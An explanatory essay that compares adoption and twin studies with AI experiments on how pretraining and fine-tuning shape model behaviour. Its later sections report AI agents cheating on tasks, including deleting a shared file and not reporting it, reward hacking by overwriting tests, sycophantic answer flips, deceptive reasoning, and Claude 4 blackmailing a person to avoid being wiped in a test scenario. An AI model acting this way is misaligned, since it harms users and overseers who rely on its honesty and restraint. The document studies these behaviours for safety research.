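Adoption studies have found the same apparent contradiction within a single sample. Kendler and colleagues describe an American study by Marie Skodak and Harold Skeels, who followed 100 adopted children to the age of 13. The biological mothers they tested had an average IQ of 86, while the children averaged about 108. Yet the children's scores correlated at 0.31 with those of their biological parents and hardly at all with those of their adoptive parents. Critics later found that the mothers' scores were probably too low, that the study had lost more of the less able children, and that about a third of the gain reflected the general rise in test scores between generations. Even a smaller gain would illustrate the point, because if adoption adds the same number of points to every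 child, the children of higher-scoring mothers will still tend to score higher than the others.

Kendler and colleagues think the same explanation can cover both averages and individual differences. In their example, each step on a scale of social and economic status is worth 0.7 IQ points, so children whose adoptive homes are ten steps higher gain 7 points. By the same reasoning, a stage of upbringing that accounts for a small share of the variance can still have a considerable effect. If the shared environment accounts for 4 per cent of the variance in a trait, then a home one standard deviation better raises the trait by the square root of 0.04, or 0.2 standard deviations, which is 3 points on an IQ scale. Moving a child from a home one standard deviation below average to a home one above would add 6 points, and a larger move would add more.

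Plomin, who doubts that parenting explains much, accepts this limit. He says behavioural genetics describes "what is" and does not predict "what could be", so a new treatment might have a large effect on a trait whatever its present causes. This shows only that large effects are possible. Enormous changes in diet made people taller, but nobody has documented a change in parenting that made a whole country more conscientious.

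### Genes that act through the home

Heritability estimates can include some effects of parenting. Children differ from birth in how they respond to people, partly because of their genes, and parents react to those differences. Suppose that some babies love hearing stories, that their parents therefore read to them more, and that the reading improves their vocabulary. Identical twins will be alike in how much they enjoy stories, how much they are read to and how many words they know. In a twin study, the effect of the reading will therefore count as genetic, even though it depends on the parents continuing to read.

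Researchers can test whether children's genes affect how their parents treat them by making parenting itself the trait in a twin study. If parents treat identical twins more alike than fraternal twins, the children's genes are probably influencing the treatment. Cheung, Harden and Tucker-Drob (2016) applied this method to several kinds of parenting of children under six. Wertz and colleagues also found, in the British sample, that mothers' affection was more similar for identical than for fraternal twins. Mothers were less affectionate towards children with more behavioural and emotional problems at age 5, even when the children compared were identical twins. Parents and children therefore influence each other, which complicates any claim that parenting causes a trait.

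Parents' genes can also affect children who don't inherit them. A mother passes on half of her genes, but the other half may still influence how patient she is or how many books she buys, and so shape her child's home. Geneticists can test for this effect by checking whether the DNA variants a parent did *not* pass on predict anything about the child. A team at the Icelandic company deCODE did this for schooling in 2018 and found that untransmitted variants had about 30 per cent of the effect of transmitted ones. Part of that may reflect parents choosing partners who resemble them, rather than what they did at home.

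The effects of parents' untransmitted genes are a weaker reason to doubt the twin results on parenting than they may seem. Both twins have the same parents, so any effect of the parents' genes on the home tends to make twins more alike, whether identical or fraternal, and the formulas count it as shared environment. This effect could be substantial for schooling, where growing up together makes siblings noticeably more similar, but for personality the low shared-environment figure limits it. That figure doesn't limit the effects of parents' reactions to their children's genes, because the formulas count those effects as heritability.

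### Whether ordinary parenting has lasting effects

The remaining dispute is about ordinary homes. In *Nurture and Nonshared Environment in Cognitive Development*, Plomin and Kawakami (2025) restate the view that adults from the same family resemble each other in personality because of shared genes, and that the environment matters mainly through influences unique to each person. Plomin adds that when researchers link parenting to differences between siblings, the same person has usually rated both. The links are modest and tend to disappear when someone else rates the child or when time passes between the two measurements.

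Wertz and colleagues designed their study to meet those objections. The raters of the mothers' speech never met the 18-year-olds, the interviewers knew nothing about the mothers' speech, and at least eight years separated the speech from the interviews. When the team also asked relatives, mostly mothers and co-twins, to rate the twins' personalities, the effect on conscientiousness rose from 0.13 to 0.23. But a mother's fondness for one twin could influence both her speech and her later rating, so the lower figure is safer. Adjusting for the twins' family support at 18 hardly changed the results, so the effects do not seem to be just a by-product of warm relations at the time of the interview.

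The team also tested whether only very bad parenting matters, by removing the 147 families with any evidence of physical or sexual abuse. The effect on conscientiousness was almost unchanged, at 0.12. The effect on openness also barely changed, though its confidence interval now just included zero. The effect on agreeableness fell by about half, to 0.07, and was no longer distinguishable from zero. This suggests that some of the apparent benefit for agreeableness came from the absence of abuse, although the smaller sample also makes the estimate less certain.

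Reverse causation is harder to rule out. Identical twins can differ by chance from very early, as the cloned fish did, and a mother may find the calmer or more attentive twin easier to enjoy. Wertz and colleagues controlled for behavioural and emotional problems at age 5 and got nearly the same results. But a checklist of problems such as fighting, crying and worrying will miss much of what makes one child easier than another, and they acknowledge that unmeasured differences could explain some of their findings. Errors in measuring affection, however, probably make the estimates too small.

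Even at face value, these results do not conflict with the twin studies. An effect of 0.13 accounts for 1.7 per cent of the differences in conscientiousness (0.13 squared). Identical twins' scores for maternal affection correlated at 0.53, so if affection has the same effect between families as within them, roughly half of that 1.7 per cent would count as shared environment and half as nonshared. The shared half, less than one percentage point, is far too small for an ordinary twin study to detect. The twin results do limit how many such effects there can be. Ten unrelated aspects of parenting, each as influential as affection and as similar for both twins, would bring the shared environment to 9 per cent, which is more than most twin studies of personality find.

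The evidence for small effects is strongest for conscientiousness, weaker for openness, and doubtful for agreeableness among children who were not abused. The study found no clear effect on extraversion or neuroticism. It is also uncertain whether the effects last through adulthood, because most 18-year-olds are still in close contact with their parents, and Wertz and colleagues have not reported how the same twins compare at 30.

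## Swapping base models and fine-tuning data

Finished AI models behave very differently, but comparing them cannot show which stage of training is responsible. For Gray Swan's *Frontier Hazard Tracker*, a public record of safety tests that opened in December 2026, researchers gave 20 AI models ordinary agent tasks in 25 scenarios and counted the runs in which the agent cheated. *OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals* (Faisal, 2026) reports that OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra cheated in 0.8 per cent of runs and Google's Gemini 3.8 Flash in 62.8 per cent. In one example, an agent assigned to free space in a shared store deleted a 9,100-megabyte file that another team was still using, then finished without reporting it.

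These two models come from different companies and differ in network design and every stage of training, so comparing them cannot separate the effects of pretraining from those of post-training. Comparing models from the same company is little better. GPT-6.2 Astra and GPT-6.2 Sol scored 0.8 and 1.1 per cent, but that could reflect similar pretraining, similar post-training or both. Models in the same family can also behave differently. Gemini 4 Neon cheated in 8.0 per cent of runs and Gemini 4 Hydrogen in 18.6 per cent.

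Cross-tuning helps separate the influence of the base model from that of the fine-tuning data, much as adoption helps separate the influence of genes from that of the home. Researchers can also fine-tune exact copies of the same base model on every dataset.

### How to divide up a two-by-two table

Suppose we train two base models with different post-training recipes and measure how often the resulting agents cheat.

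| | Recipe 1 | Recipe 2 | Recipe 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Base model A | 20% | 30% | 90% |
| Base model B | 60% | 70% | 95% |

We can write each rate as a sum of four parts:

$$y_{ij} = \mu + b_i + r_j + g_{ij}$$

Here μ is the average of all the rates in the comparison, b is how far a base model's own average lies from μ, r is the same for a recipe, and g is the remainder. With recipes 1 and 2 only, μ is 45. The base models average 25 and 65, so b is −20 and +20. The recipes average 40 and 50, so r is −5 and +5, and g is 0. Squaring these effects and adding them up over the four cells gives 1,600 for the base model and 100 for the recipe, so the base model accounts for 94 per cent of the variance.

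Replacing recipe 2 with recipe 3, which rewards agents for finishing tasks by any means, raises the average to 66.25, lowers b to 11.25 points and raises r to 26.25. This time 8.75 points are left over in every cell, which is called the interaction. The recipe now accounts for 77 per cent of the variance, the base model for 14 per cent and the interaction for 9 per cent. Moving from recipe 1 to recipe 3 adds 70 points to base model A but only 35 to base model B, partly because B started at 60 and could not have gained more than 40.

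As with the range of homes in a twin study, the result depends on which recipes the experiment includes.

### Thirty-two cognitive biases

Itzhak, Belinkov and Stanovsky (2025), in *Planted in Pretraining, Swayed by Finetuning*, introduced the term cross-tuning and applied the method to cognitive biases, the systematic errors of judgement that psychologists have documented in people. In one test, they ask the model to act as a manager and decide how much equipment to allocate to a new procedure. In a second version, they first ask whether the manager intends to allocate more than 74 per cent. A model that chooses a higher figure in the second version than in the first shows anchoring. Each bias has a score from −1 to 1, where a positive score means the model errs in the same direction as people, and zero means no systematic error. Most of the 32 scores are based on 1,000 such comparisons.

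Itzhak and colleagues chose OLMo-7B, a forerunner of Olmo 3, and T5-11B, an older Google model, as base models because their official fine-tuned versions had opposite tendencies. On a test of belief bias, the habit of judging an argument by whether its conclusion is believable, the fine-tuned OLMo scored −0.32 and the fine-tuned T5 scored 0.50. But the two had also been fine-tuned on different data. OLMo's developers had used Tulu-2, a curated set of conversations with an assistant, and T5's had used Flan, a collection of more than 1,000 language tasks with short answers.

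To separate the two explanations, the team fine-tuned each base model on each dataset separately. They ran each combination three times with different random seeds, which set the order of the training examples and the starting values of newly added weights. This produced 12 models, each with 32 bias scores.

They then tested whether the lists were more alike among models with the same base or among models with the same dataset. For each model, let a be its average distance from the other models in its group and b its average distance from the models in the other group. Its silhouette score is

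$$s = \frac{b-a}{\max(a,b)}$$

and the result for a grouping is the average over all the models. A score near 1 means two tight, well-separated groups, and a score near 0 means that the groups overlap almost completely. Grouping the models by base model gave 0.104, grouping them by dataset gave 0.028, and grouping them at random gave 0.014. Only the grouping by base model was statistically significant. When the team used about 6,000 scores for individual scenarios in place of the 32 averages, the base model still came out ahead, by 0.066 to 0.034, but the effect of the dataset became significant too.

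Itzhak and colleagues conclude that pretraining is the main source of the biases and that fine-tuning makes only minor adjustments. Their data suggest that pretraining matters more, but don't support so strong a conclusion. A silhouette score of 0.104 is low, because models with the same base were on average 1.18 units apart and models with different bases were 1.33 units apart. The variance in their scores for each run can also be divided as above. Across all 32 biases, the base model accounts for about 20 per cent of the total variance, the dataset for 13 per cent, their interaction for 11 per cent and the random seed for 56 per cent. Differences between seeds this large would be expected to give each of the first three about 7 per cent even if base models and datasets had no effect.

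More than half of the variance would count as nonshared environment in a twin study, a category that includes measurement error. Runs that differ only in random seed are comparable to the cloned fish in identical tanks. For example, the three runs of OLMo on Tulu-2 scored −0.68, −0.03 and 0.10 on negativity bias.

The overall figures also hide large differences between one bias and another. The table gives the average of three seeds for four of them.

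| Bias | OLMo, Tulu-2 | OLMo, Flan | T5, Tulu-2 | T5, Flan |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Framing effect | 0.52 | 0.47 | 0.13 | 0.11 |
| Belief bias | −0.20 | −0.23 | 0.08 | 0.10 |
| Loss aversion | 0.19 | −0.09 | 0.17 | −0.02 |
| Information bias | 0.05 | −0.05 | 0.04 | 0.45 |

The framing effect (being swayed by how a choice is worded) and belief bias follow the base model almost perfectly. Loss aversion follows the dataset just as closely. Information bias, wanting information that cannot affect the decision, is strong in only one combination. With 32 biases, a few such patterns would appear by chance. The table is therefore better evidence that biases have different origins than that loss aversion in particular comes from fine-tuning.

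Several features of the experiment probably made the base model look more influential than it is. To save money, the team used low-rank training, which freezes the original weights and trains a much smaller set of added ones, limiting how far fine-tuning can change a model. They also cut Flan from 15 million examples to 350,000. Their models achieved at least 85 per cent of the official versions' improvement on MMLU, a broad exam of academic knowledge, but reproduced the official versions' biases less well, with correlations of 0.49 for OLMo and 0.59 for T5. The two base models also differ in size and network design as well as pretraining text, so some of the base model's share may not come from the text.

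In a second comparison, Itzhak and colleagues avoided the low-rank problem by testing six models that other groups had made by fully fine-tuning Llama-2-7B or Mistral-7B on Tulu-2 or on ShareGPT, a set of conversations that users had with ChatGPT. The scores were 0.096 when the models were grouped by base model, 0.014 when grouped by dataset and −0.001 when grouped at random. This agrees with the first experiment, but there are only ten ways to split six models into two groups of three, so even a perfect grouping would arise by chance one time in ten.

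Findings about cognitive biases also may not extend to character. Developers rarely write fine-tuning data with loss aversion in mind, but they work hard on honesty, tone and political neutrality. A dataset could therefore transform a model's character without changing its cognitive biases.

### Values and political stances

Two later experiments swapped base models or data and measured values, with apparently opposite results.

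*Reward Models Inherit Value Biases from Pretraining* (Christian, Thompson and colleagues, 2026) examines reward models, which supply the scores in reinforcement learning from human feedback. Developers usually build a reward model from an existing language model. The study tested ten leading reward models, some built on Google's Gemma and some on Meta's Llama. Each model scored every word in its vocabulary as an answer to questions such as "What, in one word, is the greatest thing ever?" One developer had used the same preference data to train one reward model from Gemma and another from Llama. The Gemma version gave its top scores to variants of "Love" and the Llama version to variants of "Freedom".

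Reward models built on Llama ranked words about achievement and independence higher, while those built on Gemma favoured words about relationships, with a difference of about 0.4 standard deviations. The ten words that Gemma-based models scored highest included, on average, five about relationships and none about achievement. For Llama-based models, the averages were 3.7 about relationships and 2.3 about achievement. In earlier work that Christian and colleagues cite, the choice of base model explained 27 per cent of the variance in how differently these reward models ranked words.

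The reward models started from versions of Gemma and Llama that had already been through their companies' post-training, which could have caused the difference. But Christian and colleagues found the same difference in the word probabilities of the purely pretrained versions. They also trained their own reward models from both families with identical data and settings, and the difference persisted as they varied the source and amount of preference data. *RewardBench 2* (2025) reports the related finding that reward models slightly favour text written by their own base model, and this holds even among reward models trained on the same preference data. A preference acquired in pretraining can therefore affect an assistant both through its own base model and through the reward model that grades its answers.

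Political stances showed the opposite result. In *Value Drifts*, Bhatia, Nayak and colleagues (2025) fully fine-tuned four base models, two from the Llama 3 family and two from Qwen 3, separately on WildChat, a set of real conversations between users and ChatGPT, and on Alpaca, a set of machine-written instructions and answers. They asked the models 550 questions on 11 subjects, such as whether to stop immigration, and had GPT-4o classify each answer as supportive, neutral or opposed. Two of the researchers checked 100 classifications and agreed with 92 per cent.

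On immigration, training the smaller Llama model on WildChat raised its share of neutral answers by 38 percentage points. Nearly all of that change came in the first 9 per cent of the training steps. Training the same model on Alpaca raised the share of neutral answers by only 1 point and the share of supportive ones by 15. The other base models moved in the same directions, and WildChat produced more neutral answers on the other subjects too. Bhatia and colleagues attribute the increase in neutral answers to WildChat's replies, which came from GPT-3.5, a model that often declines to take sides.

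The later preference training had a smaller effect, at least with a standard dataset. Across three methods and three subjects, neutral answers fell by 5 to 24 points. Bhatia and colleagues call these changes minimal, which understates the larger ones. They attribute the limited effect to the data, because the preferred and rejected answers in each pair usually took the same stance. When they built pairs whose answers took different stances, preference training reshaped the models' stances.

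The two results may be compatible. WildChat and Alpaca contain answers to political questions, and the models learned to answer as the examples did. The preference data that Christian and colleagues used was not designed to rank love against freedom, so it contained less that could overwrite what the base models had learned. On this reading, fine-tuning data largely determines the behaviour it demonstrates, and the base model determines much of the rest. Testing this would require a single experiment that measures both traits the fine-tuning data demonstrates and traits it does not. Bhatia and colleagues did not try to measure how much pretraining contributed, and a neutral answer may reveal more about a model's style of answering than about its values.

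### Before and after post-training

A simpler method is to test a base model and its post-trained version and compare the results. This shows how much an actual recipe changed an actual model, but it doesn't measure what share of the model's dispositions came from fine-tuning.

Fine-tuning usually shifts sycophancy and related faults a very long way. In *How Does Alignment Tuning Shape Representations of Sycophancy and Related Cue-Induced Biases*, Gupta, Zhang and colleagues (2026) gave models multiple-choice questions in two versions, one neutral and one with a misleading cue, such as a user's remark that the answer is probably C, an irrelevant argument, or a wrong answer the model had supposedly given earlier. They counted a flip when a model answered the neutral version correctly but switched to the wrong answer suggested by the cue.

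| Model family | Flips by the base model | Flips after post-training |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 11 | about 5,950 |
| Gemma 2 9B | 62 | about 5,220 |
| Mistral 7B | 95 | about 5,630 |
| OLMo 2 7B | 280 | about 7,150 |
| Qwen 2.5 7B | 5,580 | about 3,680 |

These counts exaggerate the difference somewhat, because the prompts were in the post-trained models' format and a base model that gets fewer neutral questions right has fewer chances to flip. For OLMo 2, Gupta and colleagues also report how often the model flipped on questions it could answer. This rate rose elevenfold, from 5.3 per cent in the base model to 57.7 per cent after supervised fine-tuning, while the counts show a 26-fold increase for the finished model. In the four families other than Qwen, the base models' internal activity also carried only a weak signal of whether a cue would work, and the signal was three to five times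 stronger after post-training. All these results are for one-letter answers given without reasoning, and a small pilot by the team suggested that the internal pattern changes when models reason first.

Qwen is the exception, and its pretraining data may explain why. Its developers used earlier post-trained Qwen models to filter the corpus and write some of it. The text those models wrote may have taught the base model an assistant's faults, although Gupta and colleagues could not test this. If they are right, researchers who cross-tune Qwen would attribute to its base model traits that began in another model's post-training.

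Gupta and colleagues found that post-training creates sycophancy almost from nothing, while Itzhak and colleagues found that the base model matters more for cognitive biases. These findings are compatible because the first study measured a change in level and the second measured differences between models that had all been fine-tuned. If every company's recipe raises sycophancy by a similar amount, post-training is responsible for nearly all of it but almost none of the differences between products. Better diets can similarly make a whole population taller without explaining why some people are taller than others. The cognitive biases fit this pattern too. Before fine-tuning, OLMo and T5 scored 0.04 and −0.03 on belief bias, both close to zero. The bias appeared only with fine-tuning, and the base model affected its direction.

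*Post-training makes large language models less human-like* (Binz, Akata and colleagues, 2026) is the largest before-and-after comparison, and it tests how well models predict people's behavior. The team assembled transcripts of hundreds of psychology experiments, with 25,906,599 responses from 208,021 participants. Each transcript includes the instructions, the questions and all of one person's answers, including mistakes. In one, a participant deciding which strings of letters are English words correctly rejects "bunkpunk" but wrongly rejects "seaplane". The team measured the probability each model assigned to the participants' actual responses.

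Base models from the Qwen, Llama and Olmo families predicted people better than their post-trained versions did in almost every comparison. Models trained to follow instructions did worse by an average of 0.11 standard deviations, and models trained to reason by 0.14. Post-trained models tend to make more confident predictions, which alone would make them worse at predicting erratic people, but their best guesses were also right less often. The gap has widened as post-training has developed, from 0.02 in Qwen2 to 0.16 in Qwen3.5, even as the base models improved.

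These effects are consistent but small, and they are only indirect evidence about character, since a model can predict human errors without making them. Centaur, a model fine-tuned on human responses from an earlier version of the dataset, was an exception in the study. On new tasks, it predicted people 0.28 standard deviations better than its base model did. Fine-tuning therefore made models better or worse at predicting people, depending on its data and goals.

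### Choosing models, recipes, seeds and traits

A better cross-tuning experiment would use four or five base models of similar size and design, ideally with none trained on another's output. With only two, the effects of pretraining can't be separated from those of other differences between the models, such as network size and design. Experiments that alter a single model's pretraining data isolate the effect of that data better, but they cost far more. Outside researchers can only use models with public weights, so only OpenAI and Google could run the swap that would explain why their agents cheat at such different rates.

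The fine-tuning recipes should differ about as much as the ones companies use. A dataset written to produce bad behaviour is also worth including, but its results should be reported separately. Low-rank training is a reasonable way to save compute only if full fine-tuning of a few models produces the same results. None of the swap experiments described here includes the long reinforcement learning now used to train commercial agents, which seems more likely to cause cheating than fine-tuning on sample conversations.

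Every combination of base model and fine-tuning data needs several seeds. With only one run per combination, it is impossible to distinguish an interaction between the two from random variation, which Itzhak and colleagues' data show can be large. Three seeds give only a rough estimate for each combination, and halving the error would take twelve. *How Does Post-Training Shape LLM Value Preferences?* (2026) reports training models along five different post-training paths, then repeating all five with two more seeds. Itzhak and colleagues needed five days per run for OLMo and ten for T5 on four graphics processors, so testing five base models with four recipes and three seeds would occupy such a machine for well over a year.

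The choice of traits may matter most. An experiment limited to cognitive biases will tend to favour pretraining, while one limited to political neutrality will tend to favour fine-tuning. A fair test would include both traits that the fine-tuning data directly demonstrates and traits that it never mentions, all chosen before anyone sees the results. Researchers should also score the base models, to detect any change common to all the recipes. This is difficult because a base model does not naturally answer as an assistant. Bhatia and colleagues added the word "Response:" to their questions to prompt an answer, while *How Does Post-Training Shape LLM Value Preferences?* excludes base models from its scoring. Agent behaviour such as cheating is even harder to score, because a base model can seldom finish the kind of task on which an agent might cheat.

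## Changing the pretraining data while the later training stays the same

Cross-tuning cannot separate the effect of the text a base model was pretrained on from the effects of its size and design. Tice and colleagues isolated the effect of the text by pretraining the same network several times, changing only the text about AI. Ordinary web text includes a lot of writing about AI, from stories about HAL 9000 to technical papers on how an AI might deceive its developers. They hypothesize that a model prompted to write as an AI assistant will make the assistant behave as AIs usually do in that writing, and they call this self-fulfilling misalignment.

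### Four models with different text about AI

One model was trained on the ordinary, unfiltered corpus. For a second, filtered model, the team used lists of terms to remove documents that discussed AI or portrayed other intelligent non-humans negatively. This removed 9.3 per cent of the pretraining data, which the team replaced with repeats of the remaining documents. The other two models were trained on the ordinary corpus plus newly written documents, about 1 per cent of the total, in which an AI faces a high-stakes choice. The AI chooses the aligned action in one model's documents and the misaligned action in the other's.

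Language models wrote nearly 15 million of these documents, in forms such as research papers, news reports, lecture transcripts and film plots. For each of 2,671 test questions, they wrote about 2,800 documents of each kind describing similar scenarios, including why the AI had rejected the other option. The remaining 1,503 questions, drawn from textbook chapters on AI safety, had no matching documents and were used to test whether the effect extends to scenarios the documents were not written to cover.

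The table gives the rate at which each base model chose the misaligned action.

| Text about AI | Questions with matching documents | Textbook questions |
|---|---|---|
| Unfiltered | 45% | 40% |
| Filtered | 31% | 22% |
| Misaligned documents added | 51% | 40% |
| Aligned documents added | 9% | 6% |

A model guessing at random would choose the misaligned action half the time. On the matched questions, the unfiltered model and the one with misaligned documents were both close to that rate, and the 6-point gap between them disappeared on the textbook questions. This comparison is poor evidence that bad examples make a model worse. There is much stronger evidence that good examples make it better, because the aligned documents lowered the rate by 36 points on the matched questions and 34 on the textbook questions. Filtering lowered it by 14 and 18 points, respectively. A model with both filtering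 and aligned documents chose the misaligned action 4 per cent of the time on both sets.

The team gave every model the same supervised fine-tuning and DPO, then tested them again, this time with a standing instruction to act as a helpful, honest and harmless assistant. The unfiltered model chose the misaligned action 34 per cent of the time, and the model trained on aligned documents did so 9 per cent of the time. The gap shrank from 36 points to 25, so about 70 per cent of it remained. Post-training and the instruction together lowered the unfiltered model's rate by only 11 points, less than a third of the 36-point reduction from the aligned documents before post-training.

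That comparison is unfair to post-training. The documents dealt with the behaviour that the questions test, such as deception and power-seeking. The fine-tuning data included 150,000 safety conversations, but these were mostly about users asking for dangerous or toxic material. Tice and colleagues attribute another odd result to this mismatch: misaligned choices rose slightly when the model trained on aligned documents went through post-training. The experiment did not include fine-tuning data aimed at the same dilemmas, which might have had as much effect as the documents.

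The change in the models also seems fairly narrow. The base models hardly differed on a test of the five broad personality traits, although the one trained with aligned documents scored lower than the unfiltered one on Machiavellianism and psychopathy. The team also tried training on 881 million tokens of out-of-copyright fiction, including a *Huckleberry Finn* rewritten to give the hero a steadfast AI companion. These stories had far less effect than the documents about high-stakes decisions. One possible reason is that most of a novel is scenery and plot. Another is that a model this small cannot generalize from a story about a loyal companion to a decision about its own shutdown.

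The aligned documents modestly reduced ability. Average scores on seven capability tests fell from 49 to 45 per cent when pretraining included the documents throughout, and to 47 per cent when it included them only near the end.

### Early and late documents

If pretraining matters because it comes first, documents added early should have the most effect. Tice and colleagues tested this by adding the same kinds of document at three points. One pair of models was trained on them throughout, another only during midtraining, and a third only in a short extra stage after midtraining, which made up the last 1 per cent of base training. For comparison, the unfiltered model's rate was 45 per cent.

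| When the documents arrived | Synthetic tokens | Aligned documents | Misaligned documents |
|---|---|---|---|
| Throughout | 5.5 billion | 9% | 51% |
| Midtraining only | 0.5 billion | 6% | 67% |
| Last 1 per cent | 0.5 billion | 1% | 74% |

Late documents had the larger effect in both directions, with a tenth as much text. They also provide the clear evidence, missing above, that misaligned documents made a base model worse. It reached 74 per cent, well over the 50 per cent expected from guessing.

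After post-training, the model given aligned documents throughout pretraining had a misaligned rate of 13.2 per cent, and the model given them only in the last 1 per cent of pretraining had a rate of 15.2 per cent. Both models were presumably tested without the helpful-assistant instruction, since the first scored 9 per cent with it. With one training run for each model, a difference of 2 points could easily be chance. A developer with a finished base model could therefore get nearly all the benefit by training it a little longer on the right documents.

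These results are strong evidence against the idea that the earliest training matters most, at least for this disposition. However, during post-training the rate rose from about 1 per cent to 15 per cent for the model with late documents, and only from 9 to 13 per cent for the model that had them throughout. Early documents may have a smaller effect that fades more slowly. The comparison doesn't isolate timing, because the documents made up half of the text in the last stage when the team added them late, but only about one token in a hundred when the team spread them throughout.

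The most awkward result came from the model that saw misaligned documents throughout pretraining. After post-training, it chose the misaligned action less often than the unfiltered model. Tice and colleagues suggest that early exposure to bad behaviour gives a model a clearer internal representation of it, which later training can target. Other researchers have proposed the same explanation for why some toxic text in pretraining can lead to a less toxic model. This alone does not explain why misaligned documents added late caused a lasting increase in misaligned choices. The improvement also began before post-training. In the first 2,000 steps of midtraining, the model's misaligned choices fell substantially, even though it kept seeing misaligned documents as often as before. The team found no obvious mistake in the set-up but lacked the resources to repeat the run.

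Sam, Goyal and colleagues (2026), in *When Should We Introduce Safety Interventions During Pretraining?*, studied how timing affects a different disposition, the tendency to comply with harmful requests. They pretrained models of 1.7 billion weights on 600 billion tokens. They trained three models on safe text alone for the first 0, 20 or 60 per cent of training, then added harmful web pages rewritten to explain the danger and examples of requests being refused. They trained a fourth model on safe text throughout.

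Under ordinary use, the base models that started on the safety data after 20 or 60 per cent of training were the safest, and the one that never had any was the least safe. Those two models also did best after instruction tuning. After further training on school mathematics, which often weakens safety training, the model that started at around 20 per cent held up best.

The order changed when the models generated text with a search procedure. For some models, the team had tagged harmful passages in the pretraining data with a marker. As these models write, the procedure can drop any draft that makes the marker a likely next token. This worked best when tagging began at the start of pretraining, perhaps because the model had longer to learn which text the marker goes with.

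Starting earlier also means using more safety data, so timing and quantity changed together. Sam and colleagues respond that safety did not rise steadily with quantity, since the model with the most safety data was not the safest under ordinary use. This shows that more data is not always better, but there could be a best amount as well as a best time to start. Like Tice and colleagues, they found that explaining bad behaviour in the corpus worked better than leaving it out.

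### The same documents in a larger model

A model of 6.9 billion weights can answer questions about what an AI agent should do but cannot work as a capable agent. OpenAI's *How far does alignment midtraining generalize?* (March 2026) tested the same kind of document on a model similar in size to o4-mini, one of the company's reasoning models. OpenAI made three versions of a pretrained model. One was trained further on 230,000 aligned documents, about 340 million tokens, another on the same number of misaligned documents, and the third skipped this step. All three then went through supervised fine-tuning and reinforcement learning on mathematics, coding and reasoning problems. OpenAI left out all safety training, which could have hidden or amplified the effect of the documents.

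On the questions Tice and colleagues wrote, the three versions ranked as expected, with the version with aligned documents doing best and the one with misaligned documents doing worst. The differences were smaller than in the 6.9-billion-weight models, and smaller still on the textbook questions. All three versions chose the aligned action much more often than the small models had, which left less room for differences.

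The order did not hold in seven tests of conversation. One used real ChatGPT conversations, stripped of identifying details, that had reliably led models to deceive the user. Another gave the model an incentive to blackmail a person who threatened to replace it. On five of the seven tests, aligned and misaligned documents led to similar results. Aligned documents led to better results on the blackmail test, and misaligned ones did so on a test of concern for people's long-term well-being. On every test, both versions trained with documents did at least as well as the version trained without them.

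The agent tests measured whether models secretly broke rules and whether they cheated on impossible programming tasks, which a model can pass only by gaming the checks. Different versions did best on different tests, and their average scores did not differ significantly.

OpenAI hypothesizes that documents of either kind may make alignment failures more salient to a model, which would help it learn good behaviour during reinforcement learning. This might also explain why misaligned documents seemed to help the small model after post-training. Outside the original questions, reinforcement learning had more influence than the documents. Scores on every conversation test except blackmail rose during reinforcement learning, even though it included no safety training.

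Tice and colleagues controlled the corpus from the first token, so they can show that text about AI changes a disposition and that the change survives supervised fine-tuning and DPO. Their study didn't include reinforcement learning or anything resembling agentic work. OpenAI tested realistic behaviour after reinforcement learning, but added documents at only one point and in one quantity. Its result can't show whether spreading aligned documents throughout pretraining would make their effect last longer or make ordinary safety training work better.

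The experiments also differ in model size and in whether the model reasoned before answering, so no one can say exactly why the effect was smaller in OpenAI's model. After reinforcement learning, the effect still appeared on the original questions but did not transfer to other kinds of test. Tice and colleagues did not run any such tests, so the effect in their models may have been just as narrow.

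### Documents about reward hacking

Anthropic had already tried training on documents that describe a tendency without demonstrating it. The tendency was reward hacking, which means earning a high score in a way that defeats the task's purpose, such as rewriting a program's tests so that they always pass. *Training on Documents About Reward Hacking Induces Reward Hacking* (Hu, Wright and colleagues, 2025) describes two sets of generated documents. Claude often reward hacks in the first set, which has 150 million tokens, and never does in the second, which has 92 million. The researchers trained pretrained models on one set or the other, going through it three times. Most of the change came within the first 59 million tokens.

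In Haiku, a small Claude model, the rate of reward hacking rose from 4.1 to 7.2 per cent after the first set of documents and fell to 2.9 per cent after the second. These rates depend on loose criteria, such as whether a phone review exaggerated. The change was clearer in the private notes that the prompts told the model to write before answering, where reasoning about how to maximise reward appeared in 0.1 per cent of notes before the documents and 4.5 per cent after the first set. The worst behaviour, trying to overwrite the tests on a coding task, remained very rare. After a minimal round of reinforcement learning that rewarded only correct formatting, it occurred in 0.09 per cent of cases, compared with 0.02 per cent without the documents.

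Hu and colleagues then replaced the minimal training with more realistic kinds, either supervised fine-tuning on assistant conversations or reinforcement learning for helpful, honest and harmless answers. Attempts to overwrite tests fell to zero or close to it. The increase in deception also disappeared, except under one form of reinforcement learning, where deceptive reasoning stayed at 1.5 per cent, compared with 0.1 per cent without the documents. Some milder effects remained, including slightly more reward hacking and, after some kinds of training, slightly more tailoring of answers to users' politics. Supervised fine-tuning removed more than reinforcement learning did. The team thinks this is because the model itself writes the answers used in reinforcement learning, so they already reflect the documents.

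Another experiment suggests that training can suppress such an effect without removing it. After training some models on the documents, the team gave them supervised fine-tuning for helpfulness, and all of them then showed very little reward-seeking. The team then put them through a toy form of reinforcement learning that encouraged reward hacking. Every model got worse, but the ones trained on documents about a reward-hacking Claude ended up seeking reward much more often than the others. If that holds for realistic training, testing a finished assistant will not always reveal the effects of the text it was trained on earlier.

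### Documents about the intended character

Anthropic's later work suggests a more lasting effect than OpenAI found. In *Teaching Claude Why*, Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues (2026) investigated why Claude 4 models sometimes blackmailed someone in a fictional scenario. The model works as an agent inside an organisation and learns from its email that it is about to be wiped and that the person responsible is having an affair. Nearly all of Claude 4's safety training had consisted of chat, without the tools an agent uses. The team concluded that in this unfamiliar setting the model mostly fell back on what its pretraining text had taught it to expect of an AI in a dramatic story.

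One piece of evidence for this is that, in a related scenario about sabotaging cancer research, Claude Sonnet 4 misbehaved considerably more often when the AI was called something other than Claude. Some of its safety training may have been tied to the name. The conclusion fits the cross-tuning results, where the base model seemed to determine much of the behavior that the fine-tuning data did not demonstrate.

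To change the behaviour the model fell back on, the team trained base models on documents about Claude's constitution and on fiction in which an AI lives up to it. None of the stories dealt with blackmail, and many simply showed an AI handling difficult conversations calmly. A large set of this material cut the blackmail rate from 65 to 19 per cent, measured after a light round of supervised fine-tuning. Adding about 12,000 stories to the other documents reduced blackmail and similar misbehaviour by a factor of between 1.3 and 3. Fiction worked well here, though it had done little in Tice and colleagues' experiments. These stories narrated much more of the character's reasoning, and the models were far more capable. Kutasov and colleagues are unsure which features of the stories matter.

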